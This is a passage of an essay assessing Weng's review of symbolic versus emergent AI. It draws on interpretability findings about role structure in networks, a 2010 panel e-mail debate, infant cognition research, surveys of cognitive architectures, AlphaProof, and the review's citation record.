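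To find out what it was, McCoy and colleagues used an idea that one of them, Paul Smolensky, had proposed in 1990. If a network represented a sentence by simply adding up numbers for its words, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would come out the same. Smolensky's solution was to multiply each item, or "filler", by a code for its position, or "role", before adding. Suppose that "cats" is 2, "dogs" is 3, the subject role is (1, 0) and the object role is (0, 1). Leaving out the verb, the two sentences become:

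cats chase dogs: 2 × (1, 0) + 3 × (0, 1) = (2, 3)

dogs chase cats: 3 × (1, 0) + 2 × (0, 1) = (3, 2)

In the full version the fillers are vectors as well, and the formula is

code = W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …) + b

Here f is a filler, r is its role, and ⊗ is the tensor product, which multiplies every number in one vector by every number in the other. W stretches and rotates the result, and b shifts it, so a vector can have this structure even though its numbers look random to a human.

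The researchers fitted the formula to a trained network's vectors, then gave the formula's output to the second half of the network in place of the real vectors and checked whether the network still produced the right answer. All ten copies of the list-reversing network did so at least 99.98% of the time, provided the roles recorded each letter's position from both ends of the list. A formula that ignored position did very badly.

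The result held for four types of network, each of which learned three tasks. The two-ended formula averaged 97.3% in the worst of the twelve combinations and more than 99% in the others. Extra flexibility in the formula does not explain the success, since a version with 729 roles did worse than the two-ended version, which has 21.

The most telling result on abstraction comes from a further task, sorting letters into alphabetical order. The original order makes no difference to the answer, and the formula without positions worked well for these networks, so their answers no longer depended on a distinction that did not matter for the task. The kitten automaton similarly treats "kitten" and "young cat" alike, but here no designer or teacher told the network which lists to treat alike. The trainers did choose the task, and the correct answers contained the information that order was irrelevant,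 but the network still had to extract that information.

McCoy and colleagues found similar structure in seven large language models, starting with the vector each model forms at the full stop after a list or sentence. They also used the structure to change a model's behavior. After a model read "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", they moved "clever" from the subject's role to the object's inside the network, and the model then behaved as if it had read about a clever lawyer. The formula even worked for "scientist" as the subject of a sentence after the researchers had fitted it only to sentences where the word had other roles.

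These findings count somewhat against Weng's suggestion that symbols belong to an outside observer's description of behaviour. McCoy and colleagues supplied the symbols by choosing which roles to look for, but they could not choose which ones would fit, and editing the roles changed the model's behaviour. A symbolic description can therefore also be accurate about the inside of a network. McCoy and colleagues do not claim that networks calculate tensor products, and it is still unknown how training produces vectors with this structure.

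The study offers some support to both sides. The networks learned their structure without anyone handcrafting it, as Weng would insist, but McCoy and colleagues conclude that symbolic structure is probably important for intelligence, because networks acquire it even when nobody builds it in. The study gives little support to Weng's own network, because the abstraction appeared in conventional networks, which he had said abstract poorly.

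### Better at logic than at seeing

Both Minsky in 1990 and Weng in the review's abstract associated networks with perception and symbolic systems with abstract thought. But networks are now the strongest AI systems in mathematics, programming and language, areas that researchers had long considered suited to symbolic systems. Minsky's claim that purely numerical networks are inherently poor at reasoning has not held up. However, he said networks needed short-term memory, among other things, and today's language models have far more of it than the networks he knew.

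Perception remains a weak point. *HumanSightBench* (2026) consists of 2,876 short questions about images, covering 21 groups of abilities that range from reading text to visual tracking. Its designers chose tasks that people find easy, and language models that accept images showed consistent weaknesses on them. The benchmark compares the models' sight with human sight but not with the models' own reasoning. Still, few people in 1990 would have expected networks to be better at proofs than at simple questions about pictures.

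Weng has a possible explanation for this. Language models learn mostly from text, and the people who wrote it had already put what they saw into words. A network that learned from cameras and muscles would have to interpret what it saw for itself, and might see better for it. *HumanSightBench* cannot settle whether this explanation is right, because all the models it tests lack the bodily development that Weng requires. But language models are evidence against him on abstraction, because they became good at it without that development.

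## Whether designed structure must go, and how the review was received

Researchers who accept that networks can learn abstractions may still want some designed structure, because it reduces how much a system has to learn or makes the system more reliable. Weng's rule doesn't allow this compromise, since a single handcrafted part makes the whole model symbolic.

Several researchers challenged him on this in the spring of 2010, more than a year before the review went online. Weng and Asim Roy, an information systems researcher at Arizona State University, were organising a panel for a neural networks conference in Barcelona that July. In *Between Bottom-Up and Top-Down*, Weng and Roy (2010) asked what lies between connectionist and symbolic models. Weng posted much of the e-mail discussion on the panel's web page. The record is lopsided because he moderated the discussion and wrote most of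 the messages, but it shows how colleagues reacted to ideas he later put in the review. Minsky also took part but withdrew his e-mails.

### Models that combine rules and learning

Ron Sun, a cognitive scientist at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, had proposed modelling the mind at four levels, from its biological basis up to interactions between people. He said Weng's list of relevant disciplines left out society and culture. Weng answered that a developmental program works for any body and any social setting, so all four levels emerge without anyone modelling them by hand.

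Sun asked who had said anything about modelling by hand. He wrote that many cognitive models could already learn, some with a degree of autonomy, and that Weng's was not the first. He wanted a proof or "plenty of empirical evidence" that one model could handle everything from neurobiology to social processes. Weng replied that learning does not make a representation emergent if a designer has chosen its categories. He conceded that his laboratory's results at the four levels were "still simple", but thought they proved the approach feasible. Sun's request was fair, because Weng had tested his networks on vision and text, and those tests provide little evidence about social processes.

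Sun's own model, CLARION, shows why he disliked the phrase. It has a lower level of neural networks, which learn by trial and error, and an upper level of explicit rules. When an action chosen by the lower level succeeds, the program can add a rule that records the situation and the action, then broaden or narrow the rule based on later results. The rules are symbolic, but nobody has to write them. The designer still chooses the terms in which a rule can describe a situation, so CLARION could have the same problem as the apple robot that had no slot for weight.

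Vernon and colleagues write that hybrids are generally appealing because designers supply a framework as an advanced starting point, and the system fills it in through experience. A purely emergent system has to learn at the speed of the events around it, so it needs at least hours to learn to anticipate something that takes hours to unfold, and nobody can load the finished skill into it.

Some researchers who build hybrid systems agree with Weng that a machine should form its representations of objects by interacting with them. One robot that Vernon and colleagues class as hybrid learned to pick out, recognise and locate objects by reaching for them, without knowing beforehand what they looked like.

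The main objection in their survey is that the two approaches rest on "highly antagonistic" philosophies. The symbolic view is that perception recovers a description of a world that exists independently of the observer, while the strongest emergent view is that a system and its surroundings jointly determine what counts as real for it. A theorist might have to choose between these views, but an engineer can connect two programs without choosing. In *SAL*, Jilk, Lebiere and colleagues (2008) joined ACT-R to Leabra, a neural model of the brain, and found that the two led to a "surprisingly convergent view" of the mind despite their different origins. Besold reports that systems combining machine learning with automated reasoning have shown promise in fault diagnosis and software verification, among other uses.

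In *Representation and Computation in Cognitive Models*, Forbus, Liang and Rabkina (2017) make the stronger claim that symbolic representations are essential for capturing human cognitive abilities. Their main evidence comes from research on analogy. People can understand an atom as a tiny solar system, although electrons look nothing like planets, because in both cases small things circle a large one. Seeing this requires matching the relations between things, which a list of each thing's features leaves out. They argue that feature vectors and other distributed representations are insufficient for much of human thought, and suggest that hybrids could use the strengths of both symbolic and distributed representations.

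The networks that McCoy and colleagues studied weaken the argument from distributed representations, because their vectors recorded which item had which role. But they support the idea that relational structure matters. They also illustrate a distinction that Weng's terms do not make, since a mind may need symbolic structure even if no designer has to supply it. Forbus and colleagues could therefore be right that a mind needs the structure, while Weng is right about where it should come from.

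### What evolution may have built in

A designer might also imitate evolution, which prepared brains for the world over millions of years. John Taylor, a neural network researcher at King's College London, told Weng that genes use chemicals to mark out brain modules for different functions and guide how they connect. His group had built a reasoning robot on this principle. He said the group's networks could solve a two-stick problem that New Caledonian crows can also solve.

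Weng objected that the robot had modules labelled "concept" and "reasoning", whereas hardly any part of the brain has a function specified in advance. He appealed to genomic equivalence, the principle that the body's cells carry the same genome, and concluded that each neuron develops autonomously. That conclusion does not rule out genetic modules. Liver cells and neurons share a genome but develop very differently because different genes are active in them.

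His better evidence came from the rewired ferrets that had already encouraged his group. They were from the MIT laboratory of the neuroscientist Mriganka Sur, his *Science* co-author. Soon after the ferrets were born, Sur's team removed the normal input to the part of the thalamus that relays sound to the cortex, and fibres from the eyes grew into that part instead.

Jitendra Sharma, Alessandra Angelucci and Sur reported in *Nature* in 2000 that cells in the rewired auditory cortex responded to lines at particular angles. Cells that preferred similar angles were grouped together, as in normal visual cortex, but the overall map was less orderly. In a companion experiment, Laurie von Melchner, Sarah Pallas and Sur rewired one side of the brain and used the normal side to teach the ferrets to go to one spout after a sound and another after a light. When a light then appeared where only the rewired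 pathway could detect it, the ferrets went to the spout for light. They could also tell coarse stripes from fine ones through this pathway, but less sharply than through normal vision.

These experiments are strong evidence that incoming signals help determine whether a piece of cortex processes sight or sound, which counts against a rigid version of Taylor's view. But the less orderly map and poorer acuity could reflect some built-in differences between areas, although the surgery may have contributed to both. The experiments also did not test whether an animal is born with any knowledge of objects.

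Several psychologists disagree with Weng about whether designed structure must go. Elizabeth Spelke argues that infants start with specialised systems for representing things such as objects, other agents, number and space. In an experiment she published with Renée Baillargeon and Stanley Wasserman in 1985, five-month-olds watched a screen swing backwards towards a box hidden behind it. They looked longer when the screen seemed to pass through the space where the box was than when it stopped at the box, as if they expected the hidden box to be solid and still there. Susan Carey builds on such findings. She argues that children use innate concepts to construct new ones, such as the counting numbers, so learning remains important but does not begin from raw signals alone.

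Charles Gallistel goes further and doubts that one general learning process could do all this. He points to desert ants, which wander in search of food and then run almost straight home. If an experimenter moves an ant just before it heads home, it runs in the direction and for the distance that would have taken it to the nest from its original position. The ant must have kept a running total of its distances and directions. Gallistel compares such mechanisms to organs of the body, each with a structure suited to its job. A mechanism for adding up journeys would be little use for learning a language.

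In an e-mail to the panel's wider circle, Weng wrote that psychologists who credit babies with inborn knowledge of the physical world "are wrong", though he found their experiments useful. He could reply to Spelke that five months is long enough to learn a good deal about solid objects, and that a long look doesn't clearly show what a baby expects. The ants are harder for him to answer, because an ant that had to find the method by trial and error might not survive its first long trip. Ants show that evolution can build in a computation for a particular problem, although human thought may depend much less on such mechanisms.

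Most researchers in Weng's tradition also allow for some innate structure. Johnston (2023), in *The Construction of Reality in an AI*, surveys systems inspired by the psychologist Jean Piaget, who thought that children build their understanding through action. These researchers reject the idea that specialised innate mechanisms underlie most mental activity, but they assume limited innate knowledge as well as general learning methods. The dispute is therefore largely about how much a newborn starts with, and banning built-in concepts outright cannot settle it.

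Minoru Asada, a roboticist at Osaka University, pressed Weng on this point because he thought the panel should ask how built-in structures and social interaction make human development possible. Weng replied that structures built in for a particular task are brittle, and asked whether a baby's brain contains a model of the delivery room before birth. Asada wanted to know how much is given at each stage, from embryo to child, and said that looking only at the learning algorithm would miss something. Weng accepted that the genome enables some inborn reflexes and that body and society matter, but insisted that their effects should arise automatically. His delivery-room example is too easy a case, since the dispute is about general expectations, such as that objects are solid, not about particular rooms.

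### Undefined terms and a shared test

Paul Werbos, a neural network pioneer then at the US National Science Foundation, objected instead that the claim "neural networks cannot reason" was meaningless until somebody defined a neural network. If the term covers any system of neurons that signal to one another and learn, the claim would imply that people cannot reason either, because the brain is such a system. Werbos later offered a definition in which each neuron has an internal state, a list of neighbours and a rule for how its state changes. He thought that such networks could learn to reason, but that a narrower class, without anything like a clock to coordinate the neurons, could not match even a mouse.

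Weng replied that existing networks could not get beyond recognition and numerical prediction. He gave the example of two objects moving against a changing background, where a network that produces one label for each image has no way to select the object that matters. In his own networks, a pattern in the motor area could serve as an intention. The network found an object's location when given its type, and named the object when given its location. In tests with five objects and 400 possible positions, it recognised objects correctly about 95% of the time, with an average location error below 1.3 pixels.

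Werbos pointed to recent results by Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng, whose networks had done very well on a widely used recognition test. He had not yet read the papers when he first mentioned the results. Weng called the work good but said these networks did not handle complex backgrounds or pursue goals, and that the brain does not use convolution. Werbos answered that no one could cite object recognition as support for methods unable to match such results.

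Weng correctly distinguished naming an object from searching for one, but Werbos was right to prefer a shared test to one that Weng's laboratory had designed for itself, with only five objects. In 2012, the year the review appeared in print, a convolutional network won the main international image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and networks of that type soon dominated the field.

Weng also posted an anonymous referee's report on the panel page. The report concerned an invited feature article about his model of the brain and mind, not the 2012 review. The referee complained of exaggerated claims, a "toy example" and too few citations of recent work by others, and recommended rejection. Weng responded with his recognition figures and a list of published experiments, and compared the reception of his work to that of Galileo's and Darwin's. That September he told colleagues that the journal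 had rejected the article, partly for its length.

### Two classes or three

Weng's review does not treat hybrids as a separate class, but the main surveys before and after it do. In *A Review of 40 Years in Cognitive Architecture Research*, Kotseruba and Tsotsos (2016) classed 22 of 84 cognitive architectures (general designs for a mind) as symbolic, 14 as emergent and 48 as hybrid. If Weng's rule reclassified all the hybrids as symbolic, that class would contain 70 of the 84.

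The surveys also differ in what they use to sort the systems:

| | Weng | Vernon and colleagues | Kotseruba and Tsotsos |
|---|---|---|---|
| What decides the class | Whether a person supplied concepts | The underlying view of cognition | The form of the data and processing |
| Probabilities attached to a designer's concepts | Symbolic | Symbolic ("cognitivist") | Hybrid |
| Designed planner with a neural network for vision | Symbolic | Hybrid | Hybrid |

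Vernon and colleagues anticipated much of Weng's criticism. They wrote that designers' descriptions limit a symbolic system to conditions like those the designers wrote them for, and that adding probabilities does not remove this limit. Kotseruba and Tsotsos, by contrast, treat everything except explicit symbols and their manipulation as "sub-symbolic", including probabilities, pixels and learning from rewards. They therefore class even Soar and ACT-R, the traditional examples of symbolic AI, as hybrids.

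Kotseruba and Tsotsos's approach also has difficulties. They found that definitions in the field were vague, that developers had labeled only 34 of the 84 architectures, and that some developers called numerical data symbolic while others did not. Weng's question about who supplied the concepts is clearer in principle and more relevant to whether a machine could develop alone. But because he calls every hybrid symbolic, his classification doesn't show which parts people designed or whether those parts limit what the rest can learn.

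### A network with a proof checker

AlphaProof, a mathematics system that Google DeepMind described in *Nature* in November 2025, is a good test of the two-class scheme. It writes proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step. A neural network proposes a step, and Lean either rejects it or returns what remains to be proved. The network practises on millions of problems and learns from the proofs that succeed. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry.

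The system is symbolic by Weng's rule, because people designed Lean and the network takes in Lean's symbols. He judged AlphaGo the same way. Even if Lean were treated as part of the network's surroundings, like a calculator on a desk, the network would still receive symbols rather than the signals from the physical world that Weng wants.

Weng's objections to symbolic models apply to only some parts of AlphaProof. People translated the Olympiad problems into Lean by hand, turning ordinary language into symbols as someone had to do for the kitten automaton. This is a limitation of the kind Weng describes. But the network learned the difficult part, finding the proofs, without anyone writing down how to do it.

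The checker's rules have to stay fixed, because a checker that relaxed them with experience could accept false proofs. Fixed rules still allow new concepts, since mathematicians can define new objects in Lean from existing ones. AlphaProof is symbolic in the sense that people designed part of it, but the label doesn't show that this part makes the system more reliable. The case for keeping designed structure is strongest in fields like mathematics, where people can state exactly what counts as correct, and much weaker for a robot on a street.

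### How others have used the review

By spring 2026, the citation database Crossref had recorded 48 citations of the review, and OpenAlex had recorded 51. That is between three and four a year since it appeared in print. The review cites about five times as many works as have cited it. The totals do not separate citations by Weng and his co-authors from those by others. One of the citing works is Weng's own 2018 paper on auto-programming.

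No published rebuttal of the review has turned up. Because the review has so few citations, this suggests limited attention more than agreement. Johnston, a sympathetic reader, lists seven works with Weng as first author, including the *Science* article and the 2018 paper, but not the review.

Weng's architecture is more visible in the literature than his classification. Kotseruba and Tsotsos include SASE, his "self-aware self-effecting" design, among their 14 emergent architectures. *A Memory System of a Robot Cognitive Architecture and its Implementation* (2022) also presents SASE as an example of the emergent approach, but keeps hybrids as a third class. It would count a system as hybrid if it learned new if-then rules from sub-symbolic input, which is roughly what Sun's CLARION does.

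Other developmental roboticists have pursued a similar aim but define symbols differently. Taniguchi, Ugur and colleagues (2018), in *Symbol Emergence in Cognitive Developmental Systems*, call the physical symbol system hypothesis "simply wrong" and doubt that the brain contains strictly discrete internal symbols. For them, symbols are the words, gestures and signs that people share, whose meanings change with context and community. They think a robot should learn these by interacting with people, and eventually invent new ones that others adopt. This makes social life central, as Asada and Sun had wanted in 2010. Taniguchi and colleagues acknowledge that no computational model can yet reproduce how people create and reinterpret such symbols in the real world.
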